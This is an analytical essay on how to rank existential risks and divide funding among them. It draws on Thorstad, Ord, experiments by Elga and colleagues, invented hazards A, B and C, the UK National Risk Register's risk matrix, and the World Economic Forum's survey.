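Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If v is the value of one century, halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.5v. Halving a 0.1% risk adds only 0.05 points, but to the chance of a future worth 1,000v, so the gain is also 0.5v. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century.

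Reducing a risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering it by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk starts at 20% and 0.5v if it starts at 2%.

The model doesn't change the order of two hazards that would both end humanity, because a percentage point of risk this century counts the same whichever hazard it comes from. It can change how they rank against lesser disasters. As before, A ranks above B only if losing humanity's future counts for more than 64 billion deaths. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, about 10 billion are born each century. If every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected number of people born after this century is about 40 billion, and B ranks first. If the later risk is 0.1%, the expected number is about 10 trillion, and A ranks first. They tie when the later risk is about 13.5% a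 century.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If a century's value grows in proportion to how far in the future it is, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If an action could lower the risk in every century by 10%, it would be worth five-ninths of v at a 20% risk. In both cases, assuming a higher risk makes the benefit smaller.

### The time of perils

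The best reply is that the risk may not stay high. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Preventing extinction now would then save a very long future. The table shows Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
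|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Without the hypothesis, the same cut is worth 0.1v. The reply therefore requires a short period of danger and a very low risk afterwards. A fall from 20% to 1% would be an enormous improvement, but it isn't nearly enough to make the benefit astronomical. (The paper's text gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula give 16v.)

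Thorstad doubts that both conditions hold. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful still. He considers three reasons why the danger might pass anyway:

- *Humanity may become wiser.* He finds this too vague to support such a steep fall in risk.
- *Richer societies may spend more on safety.* The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which this eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the worst risks seem to come from technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, and countries have an incentive to leave the cost of global safety to others.
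- *People may settle other planets.* This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 this century.

He leaves open a further possibility, that advanced artificial intelligence could end the danger by managing the risks itself.

Supporters of the hypothesis don't need to be confident in it. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, a 10% cut in risk is worth about 16v, even if it would otherwise be worth only 0.1v. The benefit would be small only if doubts like Thorstad's lowered that chance to well below 1%. But the smaller the chance, the more this reply relies on a tiny probability of a huge payoff, as in Pascal's mugging.

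### When probabilities are only ranges

All these rules need a probability for each hazard, and often the most that anyone can defend is a range. Suppose A's direct existential risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 0.4%, and B's is between 0.02% and 0.6%. If both would be equally severe, there are several ways to compare them:

| Method | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the worst cases | 0.4% | 0.6% | B |
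| Average, with every value in the range equally likely | 0.25% | 0.31% | B |
| Average, with every doubling equally likely | 0.22% | 0.17% | A |
| Rank only if one is higher throughout | 0.1–0.4% | 0.02–0.6% | neither |

Comparing worst cases suits people who think that underestimating a risk is much more dangerous than overestimating it. But it gives priority to the risks people understand least. If researchers came to doubt their models of B and raised the top of its range to 1%, B would look more urgent, even if they also lowered the bottom for the same reason. And for a completely unstudied hazard, it may be hard to rule out a probability of 50%.

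Averaging reduces each range to a single number, so it always ranks the hazards, apart from ties. But someone has to decide how likely each part of the range is. The table's two averages use the same ranges but put different hazards first. The first spreads the probability evenly across each range, so most of B's probability falls above 0.3%. The second gives 0.02–0.04% the same probability as 0.2–0.4%, which makes more sense when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

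The remaining method gives a *partial order*, in which one hazard ranks above another only if its risk is higher under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. This method doesn't rank A and B against each other, but it ranks both above an asteroid impact with a risk of 0.0001–0.001%. Hazards with overlapping ranges can still sometimes be ranked. If the uncertainty about both A and B came from one question, such as how much food survivors could grow, and A's risk was twice B's whatever the answer, A would rank higher.

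A ranking of existential risks is best published as a partial order, which leaves two risks unranked when the evidence is too weak to order them. Someone with only one grant to award still has to choose between A and B. They can average over the range of estimates for each risk, state how they weighted the values in each range, and check whether another reasonable weighting would reverse the result.

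## Dividing a budget among several risks

A funder who is sure that hazard A is a bigger risk than hazard B may still do better to spend on B, because a dollar reduces some risks much more than others. To divide a budget well, the funder has to know how much each hazard adds to the total risk and how far extra money would reduce that amount.

### How separate risks combine

To find the total risk from several independent hazards, multiply the chances of escaping each one and subtract the result from 1, just as for a yearly risk over a century. For n hazards with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

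total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

A shorter way to write this is 1 − ∏(1 − p), where ∏ means the product over all the hazards.

The formula gives odd results when some risks are very large, which Ord discusses in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Suppose humanity faces one risk of 10% and another of 90%. The total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.1), or 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total by 1 percentage point, to 90%, while removing the 90% risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. The larger risk is therefore 81 times as valuable to remove, although it is only nine times as large.

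Removing the smaller risk helps only if humanity would also have escaped the larger one, which has only a 10% chance of happening. If somebody has already removed the larger risk, removing the smaller one raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points instead of 1. Work on the smaller risk is therefore worth most to people who expect others to deal with the larger one.

The hazards may not be independent. For any two hazards, the total risk is p₁ + p₂ − P(both), where "both" means that each would have ended humanity if the other hadn't. If the risks are 10% and 90%, P(both) is 9% when they are independent, 10% when the less likely hazard would end humanity only in cases where the other would too, and zero when they are mutually exclusive.

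| | Independent | Fully overlapping | Mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Saved by removing the 10% risk | 1 point | 0 points | 10 points |
| Saved by removing the 90% risk | 81 points | 80 points | 90 points |

Ord recommends trying all three assumptions to see how much the answer changes, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes by critics of the book. He also expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than they would by chance. The critics ask whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably. In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the speaker complains more broadly that people in the field usually treat risks as nearly independent when they are not.

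These complications almost disappear when independent risks are all small. If hazard A has a probability of 0.2% and hazard B has a probability of 0.1%, the chance of both is only 0.0002%, so removing A lowers the combined risk by 0.1998 percentage points instead of 0.2. The effect is still slight with Ord's much higher estimates of 10% for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point lowers the combined risk from the two by 0.97 points, while cutting the pandemic risk by one point lowers it by 0.9.

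Strong overlap between risks still matters, however small the risks are. If B could end humanity only in cases where A would have done so anyway, removing B would not reduce the total risk, and removing A would reduce it by 0.1 points, half of A's apparent size.

The formula also leaves out timing. Suppose a pandemic threatens to wipe out humanity in 2030, and something else is 99% likely to do so in 2040. Preventing the pandemic would barely improve humanity's chance of long-term survival, but it would give everyone ten more years.

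### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by their *importance*, *tractability* and *neglectedness*. Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. For a hazard, Ord usually takes this to be the amount it contributes to total existential risk. Tractability is how much a given amount of effort would reduce the risk, and neglectedness depends on how little people already spend on it. To turn these into a formula, measure tractability as the percentage of the problem that 1% more funding would solve, and neglectedness as the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase funding. Then

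benefit of an extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness.

Suppose the world already spends $20 billion on A and $5 billion on B, and 1% more funding would remove 1% of either risk. Another $1 billion is 5% more funding for A but 20% more for B. It would lower A's risk from 0.2% to 0.19%, or B's from 0.1% to 0.08%. A is twice as important, but B is four times as neglected, so the money does twice as much good if it goes to B.

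Spending is an imperfect measure of neglectedness. The critics' notes give the example of two pandemic projects that each cost $1 million but have very different effects. Both make pandemics look less neglected by the same amount, even if one achieves nothing. Timing also matters, because if a solution may be needed soon, others have less time to work on it and an extra year of work now is worth more.

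Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. In a footnote, Ord considers the idea that the same effort might change the *odds* of any catastrophe by the same proportion. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and cutting those odds by a tenth lowers the probability by 2.6 percentage points. The same cut takes 0.9 points off a 10% risk, 1 point off a 90% risk and only 0.1 points off a 1% risk. On this view, the same effort lowers the probability most for risks near 50%.

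Extra effort may do little to reduce a risk even when its estimated probability is middling, though. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers this problem for the chance that humanity's future goes very well. Someone might put that chance at about 50% because they think success is either almost impossible or very easy, and aren't sure which. Extra effort is then unlikely to change the outcome. Similarly, if a 50% risk is equally likely to be "really" 1% or 99%, cutting the odds by a tenth lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 points if it is really 50%. Forethought concludes that this kind of uncertainty only modestly lowers the value of working on flourishing. My example uses more extreme numbers, which lower the value of the work about 25-fold.

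### Funding risks in proportion to their size

When risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, Ord thinks the world should fund each one "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". By his estimates, for every $1 billion spent on AI risk, about $333 million would go to engineered pandemics, $10 million to nuclear war and $1 million to all natural risks together.

The rule applies to the whole world's spending. Ord advises individuals and small groups to focus on a single risk, chosen to bring the world's spending closer to the ideal. If the world spends $20 billion on A and $5 billion on B, it is spending four times as much on a risk that is only twice as large. A small donor who follows Ord's advice should therefore give everything to B.

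The critics object that Ord doesn't prove the rule. He credits it to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, but in what seems to be the original article, Cotton-Barratt only conjectured that the rule was the best way to divide the money.

Spending in proportion to the size of each risk is the best division under one simple assumption about diminishing returns, which is that each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same amount of it, say 5% of its original size. The benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to p ÷ v, where p is the size of the risk and v is the amount already spent on it. If p ÷ v is higher for one risk than another, moving a dollar from the second to the first does more good. The best division therefore makes p ÷ v equal for every risk, so spending is proportional to risk.

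Other assumptions give different answers. The table divides $3 billion between A and B, starting from almost no spending on either.

| How spending reduces a risk | Benefit of the next dollar is proportional to | Spending on A | Spending on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling removes an equal slice | p ÷ v | $2.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| The benefit grows with the square root of spending | p ÷ √v | $2.40 billion | $0.60 billion |
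| Each doubling halves the remaining risk | p ÷ v² | $1.76 billion | $1.24 billion |

Ignorance can be a reason to choose the first assumption. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* is about how to prioritise when people have very little idea of their chances of success, as with building an economical fusion reactor. If a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, every doubling of spending has the same chance of reaching it. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses a model of such problems to derive a formula for the expected benefit per dollar of research. The formula resembles the three-factor formula but defines tractability more exactly. Proportional funding is therefore a reasonable default for risks about which people are equally ignorant.

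The more serious objection is that people aren't equally ignorant about every risk. As the critics point out, Ord spends much of his book estimating probabilities and hardly any of it estimating tractability. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and many of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and regulation. There is much less agreement about how an AI catastrophe would happen or what would prevent it. Ord puts the risk from AI at three times the risk from pandemics. If the world spent the same on both, an extra dollar would therefore do more good on pandemics if they were more than three times as tractable as AI.

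Uncertainty about AI is not by itself a reason to lower its expected tractability, although the critics think it is. If work on AI is equally likely to be ten times as effective as work on pandemics or a tenth as effective, it is about five times as effective on average. To support their conclusion, the critics would need evidence that the bad possibilities are more likely than the good ones.

The suggestion to spend part of the budget on learning which hazard is easier to reduce is more defensible. Suppose hazard A carries a 0.2% risk and hazard B a 0.1% risk. Spending $1 billion on one of them would cut its risk by 20%, and spending it on the other would cut its risk by only 2%, but nobody knows which is which and the odds are even. Spending the money on A would reduce risk by 0.022 percentage points on average, since the average cut is 11% of 0.2%. Someone who knew which hazard was more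 tractable would reduce risk by 0.04 points if it was A and 0.02 if it was B, for an average of 0.03. If the benefit grows in proportion to the amount spent, it would be worth using up to about $270 million of the billion on a study that gave the answer.

Ord also suggests considering whether a risk is soon, sudden or sharp. A *sharp* risk is one that probably won't give warning through smaller disasters. The critics ask how to combine these qualities with the other three factors. One person might put AI first because it is probable and sharp, while another puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would make other risks worse. Probably the most useful way to settle this is to ask how each quality changes what an extra dollar would achieve. For example, a risk that gives no warning may attract less money from other people until it is too late.

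### Maximising the chance of surviving everything

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among independent risks. Let s be the present chance of surviving a particular risk, a the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance, and v the share of the budget it gets. The aim is to maximise the chance of surviving every risk,

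∏(s + a × v).

They call *a* the risk's *addressability*, which here means much the same as tractability. In their example, the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40%, or 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% makes it 4% × 80%, or 3.2%. The first option is better, even though it adds only 5 percentage points rather than 40, because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25 instead of 2.

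In general, the next dollar raises overall survival by a proportion that depends on

a ÷ (s + a × v) = 1 ÷ (s/a + v).

Extra money therefore does the most good where s/a + v is smallest. Elga and colleagues call s/a a risk's *complacency*, because a risk with a high ratio needs less attention. The best plan funds the risk with the lowest ratio first. As that risk receives money, its s/a + v rises, and when it reaches the next-lowest ratio, the two risks share any further money equally. If money remains when their s/a + v reaches the third-lowest ratio, the third risk gets a share too.

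In the example, s/a is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, for one catastrophe and 40 ÷ 40, or 1, for the other. If the budget can be split, the catastrophe with the lower ratio gets the first 20%. Each then gets half of the remaining 80%, for final shares of 60% and 40%. The chances of survival rise to 7% and 56%, for an overall chance of 3.92%. That is better than spending everything on either risk, though an equal split would do almost as well, at 3.9%.

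The model assumes that benefits grow in proportion to spending, which the paper admits is unrealistic in most cases. The model could allow for diminishing returns with a little more mathematics.

### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues tested whether people divide money in this way. They analysed answers from 2,072 Americans across two experiments. In the first, 783 people imagined that they ran an organisation devoted to reducing existential risk and had $100 million to spend on three independent risks. For each risk, they saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would reduce it. Each participant answered six problems from a set of 120.

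The participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with *entropy*, which is zero if one risk gets everything and about 1.1 if all three get the same amount. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, roughly that of a 60/35/5 split. The participants' average was 1.03, roughly that of a 50/30/20 split. This comparison seems to use the average allocation for each problem, which could exaggerate the evenness. If half the participants gave everything to one risk and the other half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split between the two.

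They also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple rule fitted to their choices, the weight on the chance of survival was only about a quarter of what the best allocations required, while the weight on addressability was about four-fifths.

The second experiment tested whether clearer information would help. One group of 797 people saw each risk described by the chance of avoiding disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw how many times higher that chance would be after spending the whole budget on that risk, such as 2.25 times for a rise from 4% to 9%. Neither group did better. The multiplying factor may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third of the others. The researchers left out everyone who failed.

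One proposal is to show decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk. Decision-makers would then not need to work out how separate projects combine.

### Why the effect is small for realistic risks

The problems in these experiments used chances of survival from 1% to 99%. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that its illustration gives humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three disasters. He argued that for risks below about 10%, one can simply add up the reductions and spend the money wherever it reduces risk by the most percentage points.

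Elga largely agreed and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D. He worked through a case with two risks. If the chances of surviving them are s₁ and s₂, raising s₁ by a small amount x raises overall survival by x × s₂, while raising s₂ by x raises it by x × s₁. With chances of 90% and 99%, a small increase in the lower chance is worth 10% more than the same increase in the higher one. With 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. For A and B, the difference is about 0.1%, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of what the money would achieve.

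So ignoring the chance of survival is a serious mistake only when some risks are very large, but spreading money too evenly can be a mistake even when the risks are small. In the $1 billion example, splitting the money equally between A and B reduces the total risk by 0.015 percentage points, while giving it all to B reduces it by 0.02. Diminishing returns would narrow that difference, and with a large enough budget, some money should also go to A.

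### Do people neglect the worst risk or favour it?

Earlier experiments seem to contradict these results. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) found in nine experiments with 3,653 people that participants put too much effort into the most likely cause of failure.

In their first study, people won a bonus only if two independent requirements were met. In one problem, the chances were 20% and 40%. By typing "ab" 45 times, participants could sometimes raise the 20% to 25%, and sometimes the 40% to 50%. Either change would raise the overall chance from 8% to 10%, so a consistent person would accept both offers or neither. Across problems like this one, participants agreed to improve the lower chance 59% of the time and the higher one 49%.

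The preference survived several changes to the task. People still favoured the weaker chance when improving the stronger one would have helped more, and when the researchers showed them the overall chance of success. In a study of 67 managers who had to get a self-driving car module ready by a deadline, 87% chose to help the team that was less likely to finish, although helping either team would have had the same effect. (People who failed the attention checks often leaned the other way, apparently because they chose the improvement with the bigger number.)

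The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lewis and colleagues offered improvements with equal effects, so any preference for improving the weaker chance counted as a bias. Elga and colleagues asked people to divide a budget, and the best division often gave much more to the risk that humanity was least likely to survive. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 20% and 40%, and the whole budget would add 30 percentage points to either. The best split gives 83% of the budget to the first risk and 17% to the second. Someone who chooses a split of 60% and 40% favours the first risk but still gives it too little.

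The tasks may also bring out different habits. People with a fixed budget tend to give every project a fair share. Lewis and colleagues mention this tendency, called *naive diversification*, but say it doesn't readily apply to their experiments, where participants weren't dividing a fixed sum. They think people focus too much on the negative features of a situation, and the most likely cause of failure is the most negative one. Giving the same people both tasks would help separate these explanations.

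For small existential risks, the worst-first habit is probably the more dangerous of the two. It would lead a funder to put all $1 billion into A, which would reduce risk by half as much as putting it into B. Lewis and colleagues similarly warn that policymakers might neglect threats that look less severe but are easier to reduce.

### Paying to survive a hundred rounds

In both sets of experiments, people had to reduce several simultaneous risks. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game in which the risks came one after another. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their earnings and ended the game. In any round, they could spend some of their earnings to reduce that round's risk, which halved with every £0.02 spent.

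Without such spending, almost nobody would survive all 100 rounds. Even if every round carried only the lowest risk, the chance of survival would be 0.975^100, or about 8%.

Halving a risk always cost £0.02, but this removed 5 percentage points from a 10% risk and only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. Counting expected future earnings, the spending was worthwhile once a player had more than about £0.40 to lose at the 10% risk, or £1.60 at the 2.5% risk. The best strategy therefore spends more in the riskier rounds and changes with the amount at stake.

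As in Elga's experiments, the participants' spending was not sensitive enough to the size of the risk. They overspent on small risks and underspent on large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly from round to round, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. But they faced only one risk at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have favoured the worst of several.

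All three sets of experiments used small or imaginary stakes, and most participants had no professional experience of managing catastrophic risks. Elga and colleagues say that researchers should repeat the work with policymakers before drawing stronger conclusions about how societies should act. Until then, the results are a good reason to do the arithmetic instead of trusting intuition, but they are weak evidence about how governments spend their money.

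### What $1 billion buys

Suppose $1 billion would cut the probability of hazard A by 5%, B by 20% or C by 10%. Preventing C entirely would remove 0.15 percentage points of existential risk, because C makes A and B more likely. Cutting its probability by 10% would therefore remove 0.015 points.

| Hazard | Existential risk removed by eliminating it | Cut from $1 billion | Existential risk removed by $1 billion | Expected deaths prevented by $1 billion |
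|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 points | 5% | 0.01 points | 0.8 million |
| B | 0.1 points | 20% | 0.02 points | 16 million |
| C | 0.15 points | 10% | 0.015 points | 5 million |

A is the largest existential risk, but the best use for the money is B, followed by C and then A. The order is the same for expected deaths, so people who disagree about how much weight to give the future can still agree to spend the first $1 billion on B.

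This result depends on the estimates of tractability. Spending $1 billion on A would reduce existential risk more than spending it on B if it cut A's probability by more than 10% instead of 5%. Spending it on C would reduce existential risk more than spending it on B if it cut C's probability by more than about 13%. The same would be true if B's non-recovery probability were below about 0.67% instead of 1%, because B itself would then add less to existential risk, while C would still make A more likely.

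A larger budget need not all go to the same hazard. Suppose each further $1 billion removes the same percentage of whatever probability remains, and the cuts to A and B apply whether or not C happens. The second billion should also go to B, where it saves 0.016 points. By then B is smaller, and a third billion would save 0.0128 points on B but 0.0132 on C. Following the advice of Elga and colleagues to compare complete budgets, these are five ways to spend $3 billion:

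| Budget | Existential risk removed |
|---|---|
| $3 billion on A | 0.0285 points |
| $3 billion on C | 0.0407 points |
| $1 billion on each | 0.0435 points |
| $3 billion on B | 0.0488 points |
| $2 billion on B and $1 billion on C | 0.0492 points |

The last two budgets remove such similar amounts of risk that nobody could reliably choose between them with real estimates. Spending everything on A is clearly worse, since it removes only 58% as much risk as the best budget.

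## Checking published risk rankings

Most people who have to choose between hazards start from someone else's ranking instead of estimating every number themselves. Three of the best-known publications cover very different kinds of risk. The first is Britain's register of possible national emergencies, which the UK government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a large survey. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is a study for the US government by researchers at RAND, a policy research institute.

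| | UK government | World Economic Forum | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Government departments, challenged by outside experts | 1,302 people from business, universities, government and other bodies | Researchers at RAND |
| Period | 2 years for attacks, 5 years for other events | 1, 2 and 10 years | 30 years, set by law |
| Likelihood | Score of 1–5, based on a percentage | One vote each for the likeliest crisis of 2026 | A description, with figures where possible |
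| Severity | Score of 1–5, based on seven kinds of harm | Average of scores from 1 to 7, over 2 and 10 years | A description |
| How they combine | Position on a grid | They don't | They don't |

### The UK matrix, cell by cell

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact and plot the two scores on a grid called a *risk matrix*.

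The impact score covers deaths as well as harm to the economy, essential services, the environment, security, international relations and public behaviour. The 2026 guide doesn't give a number of deaths for each score, but the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) does, and its top band starts above 1,000 deaths. The *National Risk Register* (2025) uses the same bands. They probably still apply, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the new edition still means up to 200 deaths.

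The table below shows the range of expected deaths in each cell if deaths alone determined the impact score. It assumes a UK population of 70 million.

| Impact score (UK deaths) | Under 0.2% | 0.2–1% | 1–5% | 5–25% | Over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (over 1,000) | up to 140,000 | 2 to 700,000 | 10 to 3.5 million | 50 to 17.5 million | 250 to 70 million |
| 4 (201–1,000) | up to 2 | 0.4 to 10 | 2 to 50 | 10 to 250 | 50 to 1,000 |
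| 3 (41–200) | up to 0.4 | 0.1 to 2 | 0.4 to 10 | 2 to 50 | 10 to 200 |
| 2 (9–40) | up to 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 2 | 0.5 to 10 | 2 to 40 |
| 1 (1–8) | up to 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 2 | 0.3 to 8 |

In the lower four rows, moving one cell up or to the right multiplies expected deaths by about five. A 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 2% chance of 500 deaths are in different cells, but both amount to 10 expected deaths. Within most of these cells, two risks can differ in expected deaths by a factor of about 25.

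The top row is far coarser because it has no upper limit. A disaster that killed 1,001 people in the UK would score 5, the same as human extinction. If the bands kept widening by a factor of five, the death of all 70 million people in the UK would score 11.

In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic and a failure of the drinking water supply share the cell for catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, even though a water failure might kill far fewer people. The pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. If 1% of those people died, a hypothetical rate, there would be 350,000 deaths.

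Scores can also change greatly between editions. The water entry rose from the lowest impact band in the 2025 edition to the highest in 2026. The UK government attributes the rise to further analysis, which found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected.

### Hazards A, B and C on the matrix

We have to convert the invented hazards' probabilities from per-century to five-year figures before placing them on the UK matrix. We assume each hazard has a constant yearly probability and kills the same share of people in the UK as elsewhere.

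| Hazard | Chance within 5 years | Likelihood score | UK deaths if it happens | Impact score | Expected UK deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1 | 70 million | 5 | 7,000 |
| B | 0.53% | 2 | 7 million | 5 | 37,000 |
| C | 1.1% | 3 | 70,000 | 5 | 780 |

All three have the same impact score, so only likelihood separates them, and the order is C, B, A. By expected deaths it is B, A, C. The matrix puts C first even though its expected deaths are about a fiftieth of B's. (C also makes A and B likelier, but counting that only raised it to second place by expected deaths.)

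The error comes from cutting off the scales at their ends. If the bands continued in both directions in steps of a factor of five, A would score 0 for likelihood and 11 for impact, B would score 2 and 10, and C would score 3 and 7. Adding the two scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying probability by deaths, because each step represents the same factor on both scales. The totals are 11, 12 and 10, which gives the same order as expected deaths. In practice officials might never plot A, since they start by setting aside unlikely extremes such as a scenario that kills everyone.

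The two assessment periods cause a smaller distortion. An accident with a 1.5% chance each year has about a 7% chance over five years, so it scores 4 for likelihood. An attack with the same yearly chance has a 3% chance over two years, so it scores 3. The government uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats change faster. This is sensible for planning, but it makes attacks look less likely than accidents with the same yearly probability.

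### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Tony Cox made a more general case against these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

The UK bands can, even below the top row, rank a risk as worse than one with more expected deaths. For example, a risk with a 6% chance of killing 250 people and one with a 4% chance of killing 950 both score 4 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 3. The first therefore has the worse position on the matrix, although it has 15 expected deaths and the second has 38.

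Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more likely hazards are less severe. In one of his examples, probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 on either scale counts as high. A hazard is a medium risk if one of the two is high and a low risk if neither is. Suppose that for every hazard, probability and loss add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is then a low risk, with an expected loss of 0.14. One with a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.05 is a medium risk, but its expected loss is only 0.035. Among these hazards, every low risk has an expected loss of at least 0.125 and every medium risk has less, so the matrix ranks each pair of a low and a medium risk in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

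Cox's example matters for existential risk because the worst disasters tend to be the least likely. Real hazards don't fall exactly on his line, though, so the example proves that a matrix can do worse than chance without proving that the UK's does.

### What a matrix is good for

Defenders of matrices can reply that nobody should use one to calculate priorities. They can argue that a matrix is still useful because it gets departments to describe their risks on a common scale, gives outside experts something definite to challenge, and helps planners see what they need to prepare for. The UK government chooses scenarios to represent the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or loss of power, and then builds capabilities that work whatever the cause.

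Lumping together everything above 1,000 deaths does less harm for this purpose. Hospitals don't need to plan for the aftermath of human extinction, and much of a hospital's plan for being overwhelmed will be the same for 5,000 deaths as for 50,000.

That is a good defence of the matrix as a planning tool, but readers also treat it as a ranking. According to the guide, businesses can use the common scales to "prioritise their actions". *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the business continuity organisation BCI, describes water failure and a pandemic as the most severe risks now facing the UK. The two share a cell in the top row of the matrix, but this doesn't establish that they are the most severe, because the row has no upper limit and risks in its other cells could be far deadlier. A risk's position is a reason to have a plan, but deciding how much to spend on prevention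 requires the estimates behind the scores.

### Hazards with no place on the matrix

The matrix covers only *acute* risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government assesses *chronic* risks, such as climate change and the effects of AI, in a separate analysis. In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied in writing that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 2026 guide still does. AI's absence from the matrix therefore isn't evidence that it ranks low, and it comes first in Toby Ord's table of existential risks.

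The assessment also focuses on harm to the UK. AlterNet quotes the 2023 edition as warning that a "nuclear miscalculation" not involving the UK would have catastrophic effects in the affected region, particularly in deaths and injuries. Yet both the 2023 and 2026 matrices place it one row below the top. A global ranking based on the worldwide death toll could put it much higher.

A risk's links to other risks can change its position. The 2026 edition has eight linked scenarios as well as 87 standalone risks, and officials must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. Water failure moved up because of its effects on other services. But the grid has no separate score for how much one event raises the probability of others, and hazard C matters mainly because it raises those probabilities.

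### The World Economic Forum's survey

The Forum, which organises the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos, collected its answers in August and September 2025. It defines a global risk as the possibility of something that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". This definition covers recessions as well as catastrophes. The list has 33 risks.

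For 2026, respondents chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material global crisis. The World Economic Forum reports that geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tools such as tariffs and sanctions against each other, came first. Armed conflict between states came second with 14% of respondents, according to *World Economic Forum Global Risk Report 2026*, a summary by the consultancy 4C Strategies. We can learn very little about rare disasters from their answers. If all 1,302 respondents agreed that hazard A had a 0.2% chance of killing everyone this century, they should still have voted for something else, and A would have come last with no votes.

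For the two-year and ten-year lists, respondents scored each risk's "likely impact (severity)" from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. The wording leaves some doubt about whether respondents were judging severity alone or also taking probability into account. Someone who considers only how bad hazard A would be if it happened should give it a 7, while someone who also considers how unlikely it is might give it a 1.

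The average then hides disagreement. Suppose eight out of ten people score a hazard 3 and the other two score it 7. Its average is 3.8, so it ranks below a hazard that everybody scores 4, even though two people think it could be as bad as anything on the list. The scale is also so short that extinction can score at most seven times as much as the most trivial risk.

A second-hand digest by Atelier Horizons gives the ten-year order as extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems, misinformation and adverse outcomes of AI. Even if that order is accurate, it means only that misinformation had a higher average score than AI. The respondents gave no probabilities, so nobody can work out the expected loss from either risk.

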